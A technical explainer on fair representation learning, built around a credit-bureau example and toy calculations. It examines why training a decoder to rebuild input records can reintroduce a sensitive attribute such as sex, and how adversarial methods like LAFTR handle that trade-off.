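# Reconstruction fidelity against information removal in fair representation learning

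## What is a fair representation, and why does it get a decoder?

Fair representation learning uses machine learning to turn records about people into new features. These features should carry as little information as possible about a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and as much as possible about everything else. The field goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), by Zemel, Wu and colleagues, which already described these goals as competing. Many methods also train a decoder, a network that rebuilds the original record from the new features. The decoder keeps the features informative, but it can also bring back information about the sensitive attribute. How much these two effects conflict depends on the data and on how the decoder works.

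### A data owner and its users

A credit bureau might hold files on several million people and sell features about them to banks, landlords and phone companies. The bureau does not know what each buyer will predict and cannot inspect their models, but it would like some assurance that no buyer's decisions will favour one sex. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a similar set of roles. The bureau is the data producer, a bank is the data user, and a government authority receives the producer's fairness guarantees.

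The division of labour between an impartial party that prepares the data and vendors that use it is older than the learning methods. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) considered an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, and a card company that used the segment to choose which credit card to show. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on trusting the card company. Their scheme needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are for the task, and it gave no procedure for people not yet on file. Zemel and colleagues replaced this scheme with a mapping learned from data, which also works for new people. The impartial party trains the mapping, and vendors may classify only its output.

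A buyer can cause unfair outcomes without intending to. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who maximises accuracy and ignores fairness, from an adversarial vendor, who sets out to discriminate. Features that stop the adversarial vendor from discriminating also constrain the indifferent one.

An organisation that both holds the data and makes the decisions has other options, such as adjusting a finished classifier's outputs. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) regard the ability to serve separate data owners and users as the only advantage still unique to fair representations.

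### Why deleting the column is not enough

The bureau's simplest option, deleting the column for the sensitive attribute and selling the rest, fails because other columns act as proxies for that attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these proxies redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The classic example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to lend in whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour.

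Postcodes can have this effect without any intent. In 2016 Bloomberg found that Amazon's free same-day delivery excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in US cities to varying degrees. GeekWire reported that Bloomberg found no evidence of decisions based on race, and that Amazon said it started with ZIP codes that had many Prime members. Fortune (2016) reported that in Boston the service left out Roxbury, which was about 59 percent Black, but covered the ZIP codes on every side of it.

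A record can reveal a person's group even if no single column is a strong proxy for it. Suppose that every feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread and with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, and that the features are independent within each group. If the groups are equal in size, the best possible classifier identifies a person's group with accuracy Φ(0.1·√n), where n is the number of features and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is 54 percent with one feature, 84 percent with a hundred and 98 percent with four hundred. Dropping the strongest proxies from a wide table therefore achieves little, and the cleaning has to act on the whole record at once.

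### The parts of the system

The table sets out the vocabulary, with the bureau as the example.

| Term | Meaning | At the credit bureau |
|---|---|---|
| X | The input record | Income, debts, postcode, payment history |
| S | The sensitive attribute | Sex, stored as 0 or 1 |
| Y | The outcome that a user wants to predict | Whether a customer repays a loan |
| Z | The code, or representation | Twenty numbers per customer, sold in place of X |
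| Encoder | The network that computes Z from X | Runs at the bureau, before any sale |
| Plain decoder | A network that rebuilds X from Z alone | Estimates income and debts from the twenty numbers |
| Conditional decoder | A network that rebuilds X from Z and S together | The same, with the customer's sex as an extra input |
| Adversary | A classifier that learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to make it fail | A stand-in, during training, for a bank that wants to know the customer's sex |
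| Audit classifier | A classifier that learns to predict S from Z once the encoder is frozen | A test that the regulator runs on the finished code |

Zemel and colleagues used a plain decoder, as did Edwards and Storkey (2015) in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) introduced the conditional decoder to the field in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, which modelled each record as generated from two independent sources, S and Z.

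Leakage is the information about S that remains in the code, and there are several ways to measure it. For example, suppose a code has only two values, a and b, and the population is half men and half women. The encoder assigns a to 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. An audit classifier that answers "man" for a and "woman" for b is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

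Mutual information measures the same leakage in bits:

I(Z;S) = Σ p(z,s) · log₂ [ p(z,s) / (p(z)·p(s)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of code and group. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. For the crude code it is 0.28 bits, out of the one bit needed to determine a person's sex.

Maximum mean discrepancy is a distance between the two groups' codes. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two groups' average values of a function, over a fixed class of well-behaved functions. In practice one computes its square from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two codes are:

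MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 · (average k across the groups)

With a = 0, b = 1 and the kernel k(z,z′) = exp(−(z−z′)²), the crude code scores about 0.46. Louizos and colleagues point out that with a Gaussian kernel like this one, and enough data, the measure is zero only if both groups' codes have the same distribution. Equal averages don't guarantee this. If every man had the code 0 while half the women had −1 and half had +1, the averages would be equal, but anyone could still tell the groups apart by their codes.

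### From an independent code to equal decisions

Leakage is a property of the code, but customers are affected by decisions. Two conditions on decisions are common in the field. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. For example, if 40 percent of male applicants get loans, 40 percent of female applicants must too. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the decision to be independent of S among people with the same true outcome Y.

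A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity. Suppose a bank approves 90 percent of the customers who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default, among both women and men, so that equalized odds holds. If 80 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men would repay, the bank approves 76 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because even a perfect predictor can violate it.

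A code that is independent of S delivers demographic parity for every classifier that uses only the code. Write Ŷ for the decision and s for a group:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = Σ P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z) · P(Z=z | S=s), summed over all codes z

The first factor does not depend on s because the classifier receives only z. If Z and S are independent, the second factor does not depend on s either, so the approval rate is the same in both groups. This holds whatever the classifier's purpose or quality, so it covers the adversarial vendor as well as the indifferent one.

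The guarantee assumes that the bank uses only Z. If the bank combines Z with addresses from its own files, S re-enters the first factor and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also does not imply equalized odds, which requires Z to be independent of S among the repayers and among the defaulters separately. This is why Madras and colleagues give their adversary the label Y when they aim for equalized odds.

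Real codes are never perfectly independent of S, so the graded version of the result that Madras and colleagues prove is more useful. If an adversary's score is its hit rate on men plus its hit rate on women, minus one, then the gap in approval rates that any classifier can produce from Z is at most the best possible adversary's score. For the crude code that score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and a bank that approves exactly the customers with code a produces a gap of 0.6. McNamara and colleagues state an equivalent bound in terms of error rates. Both bounds refer to the best possible predictor of S, and a classifier trained to predict S may do much worse.

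### Why add a decoder

Nothing so far requires the code to be useful. An encoder that gives every customer the same twenty numbers leaks nothing and satisfies demographic parity for every buyer, but its code is worthless. Edwards and Storkey note that the contest between encoder and adversary has this trivial solution, so the training needs another constraint. A decoder provides one. Given a constant code, it minimizes squared error by returning the average record for everybody, which leaves an error equal to the total variance of X. Any code that helps the decoder tell customers apart lowers that error.

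Training the encoder on a prediction task would also rule out the constant code. If the bureau knew that every buyer wanted to predict loan repayment, it could train the encoder on that task and skip the decoder. Edwards and Storkey likewise say that the reconstruction term can be dropped if there is no plan to reuse the code. But an encoder trained only to predict repayment may not suit the phone company, which wants to predict something else. Madras and colleagues left reconstruction out when they trained and tested on one known task, but included it in an experiment with ten later tasks, each predicting whether a patient would file an insurance claim for a particular condition. They argue that without reconstruction, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original label.

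The main argument for fair representations is still that they can be reused across tasks. *KINDER* (2026) motivates general-purpose codes by noting that a fairness constraint fitted to one task may not carry over to another. In practice, though, existing approaches typically need a separate model for each downstream task, according to *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which still uses the 2013 method as a baseline.

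Labels may also be missing, and reconstruction needs only X. For example, often only the bank that made a loan knows whether the customer repaid it. McNamara and colleagues design their method so that the producer never needs Y. When only some records have labels, Louizos and colleagues use the model's own classifier to fill in the missing ones during training. They also warn against training without any labels, because if S and Y are correlated, the resulting code can be random or degenerate with respect to Y.

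Sometimes the goal is to produce the rebuilt record itself. Edwards and Storkey trained a network to remove surnames printed on photographs of faces, and the cleaned image was the output that mattered. The bureau might prefer to sell a table with the familiar columns for income and debts, because a bank's analysts can read those but can't interpret twenty abstract numbers. McNamara and colleagues keep their cleaned data in the format of X for this reason.

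Keeping cleaned records close to the originals also helps preserve individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Suppose a decision rule satisfies this principle on the original records, meaning that no two people's chances of approval differ by more than the distance between their records. Suppose also that cleaning moves a record by more than ε for at most a share δ of people. McNamara and colleagues show that if the permitted difference is increased by 2ε, the same rule applied to the cleaned records violates the principle for at most a share 2δ of random pairs. This is because each person in a pair has at most a δ chance of their record moving by more than ε, and when neither record moves that far, the distance between them grows by at most 2ε.

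### The three-part loss

These demands fit into one training objective, which Zemel and colleagues wrote down for their own model and Edwards and Storkey put in general form:

L = α · C(X,Z) + β · D(Z,S) + γ · E(Y,Z)

C is the reconstruction error, the average squared distance between X and the decoder's output. D is the removal penalty, which grows with leakage. E is the error of a classifier that predicts Y from Z. The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ, which are zero or larger. Setting α to zero gives a system for one known task, and setting γ to zero gives one that needs no labels.

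The 2013 model uses a simple form for each of the three terms. Its code is a set of probabilities over "prototypes", which are typical points in the space of records. A customer has a higher probability for prototypes closer to their record. The removal penalty is the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, summed over all prototypes. The decoder returns the average of the prototypes, weighted by the customer's probabilities, and the classifier also uses a weighted average. Edwards and Storkey used neural networks for all the parts and an adversary's success as D, so training alternates between improving the adversary and improving everything else.

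Zemel and colleagues tested their model on credit, census and hospital data. On the census data, with sex as S, no prototype's probability differed between the groups by more than 0.0027. They also took the code they had trained for predicting income and used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7 percent lower than with a predictor that worked directly from the records, and the gap between the sexes in positive predictions was more than 97 percent smaller. This was encouraging, but one extra task on one dataset is weak evidence for a claim about unknown tasks. They also fixed the reconstruction weight at 0.01, while the prediction weight ranged from 0.1 to 10. Because the terms have different scales, we cannot tell from the weights alone how much the decoder contributed.

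The removal penalty can conflict with prediction when Y and S are correlated. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that removal cannot be both effective and harmless to performance if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. With a plain decoder, the penalty also conflicts with reconstruction, even before a task is chosen. Where X carries information about S, as it does through the postcode, keeping that information in Z lowers the reconstruction error but raises the removal penalty.

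## Why does rebuilding the input bring the sensitive attribute back?

A plain decoder works from the code alone, so anything that a rebuilt record reveals about a customer's sex was already in the code. Information theory has a general form of this observation, the data processing inequality. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, put it simply: applying a function to data cannot create information that the data lacked. With X̂ for the rebuilt record,

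I(X̂;S) ≤ I(Z;S)

The same holds for the accuracy of audit classifiers. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the sex of 80 percent of customers from their rebuilt records. Then anyone who has the codes can run the decoder, apply that classifier to the output and also be right 80 percent of the time. The best classifier on the codes is therefore at least as accurate as the best one on the rebuilt records, whatever networks the bureau uses.

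If reconstruction is perfect, X̂ equals X, so the code leaks at least as much about S as the original record does. An encoder that receives only X cannot add information about S, so the code leaks exactly I(X;S).

Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, derive the demographic parity guarantee for independent codes from the same inequality. The inequality also applies to decoders. If the code is independent of sex, the rebuilt records have the same distribution for men and women, so they cannot match the originals where those differ by group. Optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change, gives the smallest error possible under this constraint. The argument does not cover a conditional decoder, such as the one in *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021).

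### Two groups on a line

The inequality gives no figure for a decoder that makes some errors, but a small example does. Let each record be a single number X. The two groups are equal in size, and X follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both, with average −1 in one group and +1 in the other. Write s = −1 or +1 for the group. The encoder receives s along with X and sends

Z = X − t·s

which moves each group a distance t towards the other. The decoder returns Z unchanged.

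Every rebuilt record is off by t, so the reconstruction error is t². The group averages in the code are −(1−t) and +(1−t). The best audit classifier uses only the sign of Z and has accuracy Φ(1−t).

*Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017) solves a more general version of this problem. Among encoders that shift each group by a constant, the best one for two equal groups moves both by the square root of the permitted squared error, as here. The paper also covers an encoder that does not receive s and may only add a constant and normal noise. Its best choice is to put the whole permitted error into noise, and the result is much worse:

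| Shift t | Reconstruction error | Audit accuracy after the shift | Audit accuracy after noise with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 58% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 76% |

Removing the sensitive attribute completely by shifting adds a reconstruction error of 1, which is half of X's total variance of 2. The first half of the shift adds only 0.25 of that error and lowers the audit accuracy by 15 points, while the second half adds 0.75 and lowers it by 19 more.

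Now let training choose t. Give reconstruction the weight a, and give the weight b to a removal penalty equal to the squared gap between the group averages:

L = a·t² + b·(2(1−t))²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = 4b / (a + 4b)

With equal weights, t is 0.8 and an audit classifier is still right 58 percent of the time. With b ten times as large as a, t is 0.976 and the accuracy is 51 percent. No finite b brings t to 1, which would be complete removal. Close to that point the squared gap is almost flat, so restoring a little of the sensitive attribute barely increases the penalty but still reduces the reconstruction error at a steady rate, and training therefore always restores some of it.

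Whether some leakage remains at every finite weight depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty were the absolute gap, 2(1−t), the optimum would be t = b/a while b is below a, and from b = a onwards the code would carry no information about the attribute. Zemel and colleagues used an absolute difference in 2013. Edwards and Storkey train their adversary on log-loss, and Kairouz and colleagues show that with the best possible adversary this amounts to minimizing the mutual information between code and attribute. For small gaps, mutual information grows with the square of the gap, so an ideal log-loss adversary leaves some leakage at any finite weight, just as the squared gap does.

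A decoder can do slightly better than returning Z unchanged. A code of +2 more often belongs to the group with the higher average, which the encoder moved down, so a better decoder adds a little to Z. The ideal correction for squared error is t·tanh((1−t)·Z), which is t times the expected value of s given the code. It lowers the error from 0.25 to about 0.20 at t = 0.5, and from 0.64 to about 0.62 at t = 0.8. At t = 1 the correction is zero, because the code then contains no information about the group. With equal weights, the optimal t falls from 0.80 to about 0.78, and the audit accuracy rises from 58 to 59 percent. A better decoder uses the remaining leakage to reduce error, which slightly increases the benefit of keeping it.

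When the groups differ in size, closing the gap with the least reconstruction error puts most of the distortion on the smaller group, which matters for fairness. This happens because the error is averaged over all customers. Suppose men are three quarters of the customers. By the formula in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, the average squared error is then smallest when the women move by 1.5 and the men by 0.5. That average falls from 1 to 0.75, but the squared error is nine times larger for a woman than for a man.

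### The same error with and without the leak

Removing the group information loses half of the variance in the one-number example, but it can lose almost none in a wide table. The hundred independent features from the previous section each have variance 1 within groups and group averages 0.2 apart, and together they identify a customer's group with 84 percent accuracy. Each feature has a total variance of 1.01, so the whole record has 101. Equalizing the averages moves every feature by 0.1, which loses 0.01 of variance per feature and 1 per record, or about 1 percent of the total.

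Both examples have the same structure. The sum of the hundred features, divided by ten, has variance 1 within each group and averages of −1 and +1, like X in the smaller example. In every direction perpendicular to this sum, the two groups have identical distributions. Removal therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error in both cases, and the share is smaller in the wide record only because there is much more to rebuild. A classifier can ignore the rest of the record and use the sum alone.

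Reconstruction error and leakage are thus different quantities, and neither determines the other. Here are several codes for the hundred-feature record, with a decoder that makes no attempt to correct them:

| Code | Error as a share of total variance | Best audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 0% | 84% |
| The record without one direction in which the groups agree | 1% | 84% |
| The record with independent noise on every feature | 1% | 84% |
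| The record with the group averages equalized | 1% | 50% |
| The record without the sum of its features | 2% | 50% |
| Only the sum of the features | 98% | 84% |

Three of these codes have an error of 1 percent, but only one of them hides the group. The noise barely helps here because it is spread over a hundred directions, while the group information leaks through only one. Kairouz and colleagues derive the best way to distribute independent normal noise over features, which is to add more where the group averages are further apart relative to the spread, and none where a feature's own spread already hides the gap. When all features are alike, as here, this rule cannot improve on spreading the noise evenly. Deleting the sum works much better. Its error is 2 percent, twice that of the shift, but the encoder does not need each person's sex as an input.

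Averaging the squared error over features instead of summing it, as many software libraries do by default, also affects training. In the hundred-feature example, it divides the reconstruction term by a hundred. If the penalty is still the squared distance between the two groups' average records, equal weights give t = 0.998 and an audit accuracy of 50.1 percent, compared with 58 percent when the error is summed. Two bureaus could therefore report the same weights but sell codes with very different leakage.

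McNamara and colleagues also found this trade-off in real records when they trained their cleaning network on census data with 110 columns and criminal-justice data with 79. As they raised the removal weight, the possible gap in decisions between groups fell and the average reconstruction error rose on both datasets, but the error in predicting income or reoffending rose only slightly. They suggest that removing S does little harm to a prediction if factors uncorrelated with S also predict the outcome. That is plausible, and it means reconstruction error can overstate what a buyer loses.

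Reconstruction error only loosely constrains what a code contains. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found that image models with the same reconstruction error on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent accuracy when their features were used for classification. Those labels were object classes, not sensitive attributes, but the reasoning applies to any label that accounts for little of the variance.

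### What a narrow code keeps

In the hundred-feature example, a smaller code keeps the sensitive attribute while dropping other details. The sum of the features has a total variance of 2, counting the difference between groups, and every perpendicular direction has a variance of 1. The sum is therefore the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder compute only weighted sums, learns the subspace of the data's top principal components when trained on squared error. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) traces this result to papers from 1988 and 1989, and Kunin (2019) restates it in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026)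 prove the case of a single unit that shares its weights between encoder and decoder. They show that the weights with the lowest error point along a direction of greatest variance, whatever the distribution of the data.

If the bureau compresses the hundred features into one number with a linear autoencoder, that number is the sum of the features, up to scale. It retains 2 percent of the variance and all of the information about sex. An audit classifier predicts sex correctly 84 percent of the time, the same as with the full record.

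Training a model to rebuild its input does not always bring the sensitive attribute back. Results from Conde Mendes and colleagues for very wide data imply that a group difference of this size becomes visible in the leading component only when there are more records than features. A bureau with millions of files meets that condition. According to *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, training can also get stuck in directions where the data have no variance, if the code is narrow and the starting weights are large.

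The hundred-feature table is also a special case, because nothing in it varies more than the group direction. Suppose we add another feature that is independent of the rest, with variance 3 and the same distribution in both groups. A one-unit linear autoencoder now keeps only this feature and leaks nothing. A two-unit one also keeps the sum, which brings back the whole leak and raises the audit accuracy from 50 to 84 percent.

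Statisticians who look for hidden groups in data have known for decades that variance is a poor guide to group differences. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for two normal groups that the components with the largest variance do not necessarily hold the most information about the groups. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) repeated Chang's simulated example with 300 points in 15 dimensions. The first two components did not show the groups. Separating the groups took the first component and the last, which a narrow autoencoder would have dropped before any other. However, *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) gives conditions under which principal components do separate two groups when features far outnumber records. Whether a narrow code hides S depends on where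 S lies among the components, so a bureau has to check its own data.

Achille and Soatto show that if a code Z keeps everything relevant to a task Y, its information about a variable that is independent of Y is at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). Compressing the code lowers I(Z;X) and therefore this limit. But when the task is to rebuild X, any attribute that leaves traces in X is part of the task, so the limit does not apply to it.

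With nonlinear networks, checking the principal components is not enough to rule out leakage of the sensitive attribute. Conde Mendes and colleagues study data with two hidden factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. Only one of them shows up in the covariances between features, so a linear autoencoder misses the other entirely. A nonlinear autoencoder with one hidden unit can pick up both. This works with the ReLU activation function for many distributions, although they note counterexamples, and it fails with tanh when the dependence is through the square of the factor that shows up in the covariances. The nonlinear autoencoder also reconstructs new data less accurately. If sex were the factor missing from the covariances, the model with the worse reconstruction would be the one that leaks it.

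### The choice of error measure

Everything so far used squared error, which weights each direction in proportion to its variance, so the weights depend on the units of the columns. Rescaling all columns to variance 1, a routine step before training, reduces the extra feature's variance from 3 to 1. The sum of the other hundred features is then the first principal component again, and the one-unit code, which previously leaked nothing about the sensitive attribute, now reveals it completely.

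In photographs, squared pixel error depends more on large areas of similar brightness than on fine detail. Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on small images after removing part of the pixel variance. Accuracy was 45 percent with the top components, which account for 90 percent of the variance, and 55 percent with the bottom components, which account for only 20 percent. They also found that autoencoders learn the top components first and reach the others only after long training. An attribute that shows in overall brightness would then enter the code early, while one that shows in the shape of an eyebrow would enter late or never. If training stopped early, the absence of the second attribute could be mistaken for successful removal.

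A perceptual measure compares images by the features that another trained network computes from them. Using one can drastically change the relative loss in fidelity from removing the sensitive attribute. Suppose the measure in the hundred-feature example uses only two scores, the scaled sum of the features and one direction in which the groups agree. The two scores have a total variance of 3. Equalizing the groups still adds an error of 1, but that is now 33 percent of the total variance, up from 1 percent. Good reconstruction therefore depends more on the attribute when the measure is sensitive to it.

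Negative log-likelihood works differently because the decoder returns a probability distribution over records instead of a single record. If that distribution is normal with a fixed width, the measure is squared error on another scale. But a more flexible decoder can put probability on two separate possibilities. In the earlier example of two groups on a line, with complete removal and values of X rounded to two decimals, the true record given the code is equally likely to be Z − 1 or Z + 1. A decoder that returns this distribution has a loss of one bit, compared with the roughly nine bits needed to describe the record without the code. Under squared error, the same code gives a loss of half the total variance.

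For records with finitely many possible values, a version of the data processing argument then puts a number on the conflict:

leakage + reconstruction error ≥ I(X;S), all in bits

The code and the bits the decoder is missing together determine X, so together they contain everything X reveals about S. In the example, I(X;S) is about 0.49 bits, so a code that reveals nothing about S must leave the decoder missing at least that many bits. With two groups, this minimum never exceeds one bit. A record with a hundred columns may take hundreds of bits to describe, so a loss of this size is hard to notice.

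If an error measure is barely sensitive to an attribute, a model can remove that attribute with little increase in measured error, but the resulting changes may be unfair. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine neural networks that compress photographs of faces into very few bits. For one network, they plotted two standard measures of image quality, one based on squared pixel error and the other on local structure, against the size of the compressed code. The curves were almost identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Yet as the codes shrank, African faces came out with lighter skin, while the other groups changed less.

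To measure this, Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers for traits such as skin type, eye shape and hair type on the original photographs and applied them to the rebuilt ones. Differences in accuracy between racial groups revealed bias that the quality measures had missed. The diffusion-based models had a severe skin-type bias against African faces, but the model trained with an adversarial realism loss did not. Part of the accuracy gap came from the classifiers, whose error rates on blurred images differ by skin colour, but human annotators confirmed that the compression had changed some faces. Qiu and colleagues attribute that change to an uneven mix of traits in the training data, which fits the two-group calculation, where the smaller group moves further. Training on a racially balanced set of faces reduced the bias in only some cases.

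## What happens when reconstruction and removal are trained in one loss?

In the two-group example, a formula gave the best compromise between reconstruction and removal. Designers of real systems have to search for it by gradient descent, which changes the networks' parameters a little at a time to lower the loss. If an adversary supplies the removal penalty, the penalty changes as the adversary learns during the search. Training can therefore stop at a code that leaks more information and allows less accurate reconstruction than another code the same networks could have produced.

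### One round of adversarial training

The system that Edwards and Storkey built has an encoder, a decoder, an adversary and a predictor, which estimates the outcome Y from the code. A round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws a small random batch of records, with S and Y for each.
2. The encoder computes the codes. From these, the decoder rebuilds the records, the predictor estimates Y and the adversary estimates S.
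3. The program computes the reconstruction error C, the prediction error E and the removal penalty D. Here D is minus the adversary's log-loss, so it is higher when the adversary predicts S better.
4. In every other round, the program adjusts the adversary to raise the three-part loss L. In the rounds between, it adjusts the other three networks to lower L.

Only D depends on the adversary's parameters, so the adversary's step improves its predictions of S. Reconstruction and removal conflict in the encoder's step, which sums the gradients of C, D and E, weighted by α, β and γ. The decoder's gradient comes from C alone, so the decoder is not penalized for using whatever the code reveals about S.

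Ideally, the program would retrain the adversary fully after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey consider this unrealistic and instead alternate single steps between the two, without a proof that this converges. *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) trains its encoders and adversary simultaneously through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoders. Its loss combines reconstruction, clustering and fairness terms, with weights that the designer sets by hand.

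### An adversary can be too strong or too weak

Edwards and Storkey warn that an adversary that predicts S too well gives the encoder weak gradients, and one that predicts it badly gives uninformative ones. The two groups on a line show both problems. Suppose the adversary estimates the probability of the group s = +1 as σ(w·Z), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and w is a slope that the adversary learns. The removal penalty then pushes the shift t upwards with a force of

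w · (average probability that the adversary gives to the wrong group)

With group averages of −1 and +1 and no shift yet, the ideal adversary has a slope of 2 and a force of 0.45. An untrained adversary might start with a slope of −1, which predicts the groups the wrong way round. Its force is −0.70, so it pushes the groups apart more strongly than the ideal adversary would pull them together. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) describes the general pattern as a paradox in which the encoder tends to make its largest changes when the adversary's predictions are worst.

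If the group averages are instead −4 and +4, the best slope is 8, the adversary is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, and the removal force is only 0.0004, about a thousandth of its previous value. With a removal weight 100 times the reconstruction weight, the loss is lowest at a shift of 3.92, where the audit accuracy is 53 percent. But training that starts with no shift stops at a shift of t = 0.02, where the removal force already balances the pull of reconstruction. An audit can still identify almost everyone's group from the code, even though the adversary was ideal at every step.

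Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold, such as 90 percent, and pausing the other networks' training when the adversary's accuracy fell below a lower threshold, such as 60 percent. This sometimes improved the results.

### The first adversarial experiments

Edwards and Storkey tested their system on the Adult and Diabetes datasets. Adult contains 45,222 census records with 102 columns, and the task was to predict an income above $50,000, with sex as S. Diabetes contains about 100,000 hospital records with 235 columns, and the task was to predict readmission, with S indicating whether the patient was Caucasian.

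Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the clustering method that Zemel and colleagues published in 2013. For each method, they trained models with 100 random settings of the loss weights and network sizes, and repeated this on five random splits of the data. They scored each model by its accuracy minus a multiple of the gap in positive decisions between the groups. For each multiple from 0 to 3, they picked the model with the best score on validation data and reported its results on test data.

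The adversarial models scored higher at every multiple on both datasets. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference, each based on five pairs of results, excluded zero for most multiples on Adult and for multiples up to about 2 on Diabetes. The clustering method was sensitive to its starting values and often got stuck, so part of the adversarial models' advantage may come from being easier to train.

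Edwards and Storkey did not measure the conflict between reconstruction and removal in these tests. They fixed the reconstruction weight at 0.05 in every run of both methods, and drew the removal weight from 0 to 50 and the prediction weight from 0 to 10. They judged the models by accuracy and the gap in decisions, not by reconstruction error. They did examine the trade-off between removal and prediction. On the Adult data, the gap in decisions shrank roughly linearly as the removal weight grew relative to the prediction weight, then levelled off.

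Reconstruction mattered much more in their experiment with surnames on photographs, where the rebuilt picture was itself the output. They used 10,168 greyscale faces and added text at a random place in half of the training pictures. S recorded whether a picture had text, and the adversary's input was the rebuilt picture instead of a hidden code. The reconstruction weight was 1 and the removal weight was 10. A separate classifier estimated the probability of text in each patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the system copied the patch unchanged unless that probability was above 70 percent. Only patches above the threshold went through the autoencoder, which confined the conflict between reconstruction and removal to a small part of each picture.

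The cleaned faces looked plausible, although zooming in revealed artefacts. Edwards and Storkey had text-free versions of the validation photographs, and they chose their settings by the squared distance between the cleaned faces and these versions. Removing the text reduces that distance, so by this measure removal also improves fidelity. A credit bureau has no clean versions to compare with, because nobody knows what a woman's record would look like if her sex had not affected it.

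### LAFTR and its ten later tasks

Madras and colleagues developed this design into LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). It has the same four kinds of network and also alternates single training steps. Unlike the earlier design, LAFTR gives the decoder S along with the code, so reconstruction depends less on the code containing S.

The adversary's loss also differs. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's error within each group separately, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. Their example is a one-bit code in a population that is 95 percent group 0. Group 1 makes up 40 percent of people with code 1 and 3 percent of people with code 0. An adversary trained on log-loss learns these two probabilities, but since both are below one half, its best guess is group 0 for everybody, and its guesses show no difference between the groups. An adversary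 that counts both groups equally guesses group 1 for everyone with code 1, and its score of 0.37 shows that decisions based on the code could differ between the groups. This argument is weakened by the fact that it concerns only the adversary's yes-or-no guesses. In Edwards and Storkey's system, the encoder's gradient comes from the probabilities, which still differ greatly between the two codes.

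Madras and colleagues varied the removal weight from 0.1 to 4 in their classification tests on the Adult data, which used no decoder. When the gap between groups was small, the adversary designed for a particular fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attribute to unstable training.

The study of transfer to new tasks used the Heritage Health data, which cover the insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute S was whether a patient was over 70. The original label was whether the patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of dying in the next several years, was above zero. The study set the reconstruction weight to 1 to protect information that new tasks might need, and the prediction weight to zero because that worked better in practice. The adversary still received the label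 because the aim was equalized odds.

After training the encoder, Madras and colleagues froze it and, for each of the ten most common groups of medical conditions in the insurance claims, trained an ordinary classifier on its codes. They compared these classifiers with ones trained directly on the patients' records and with ones trained on the internal features of three other networks. All three networks had been trained to predict the Charlson index. The first had no fairness measure, the second had a fairness penalty on its decisions, and the third had an adversary that received only the network's predictions and the true labels.

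LAFTR had the smallest equalized-odds gap, which is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, on seven of the ten tasks. On one of the seven, LAFTR's gap was 0.199, compared with 0.419 for the classifier trained directly on the records, but on another it was 0.019 compared with 0.020. On average, LAFTR reduced the gap by about 20 percent relative to direct training and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transfer methods.

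Madras and colleagues also trained an audit classifier to predict the age group from each set of codes:

| Source of the code | Maximum mean discrepancy | Audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.011 | 78.7% |
| Network with a fairness penalty | 0.0014 | 78.4% |
| Output-only adversary, no reconstruction | 0.0011 | 78.6% |
| Output-only adversary, with reconstruction | 0.000034 | 78.7% |
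| LAFTR | 0.000027 | 76.1% |
| Always guessing the larger group | – | about 74% |

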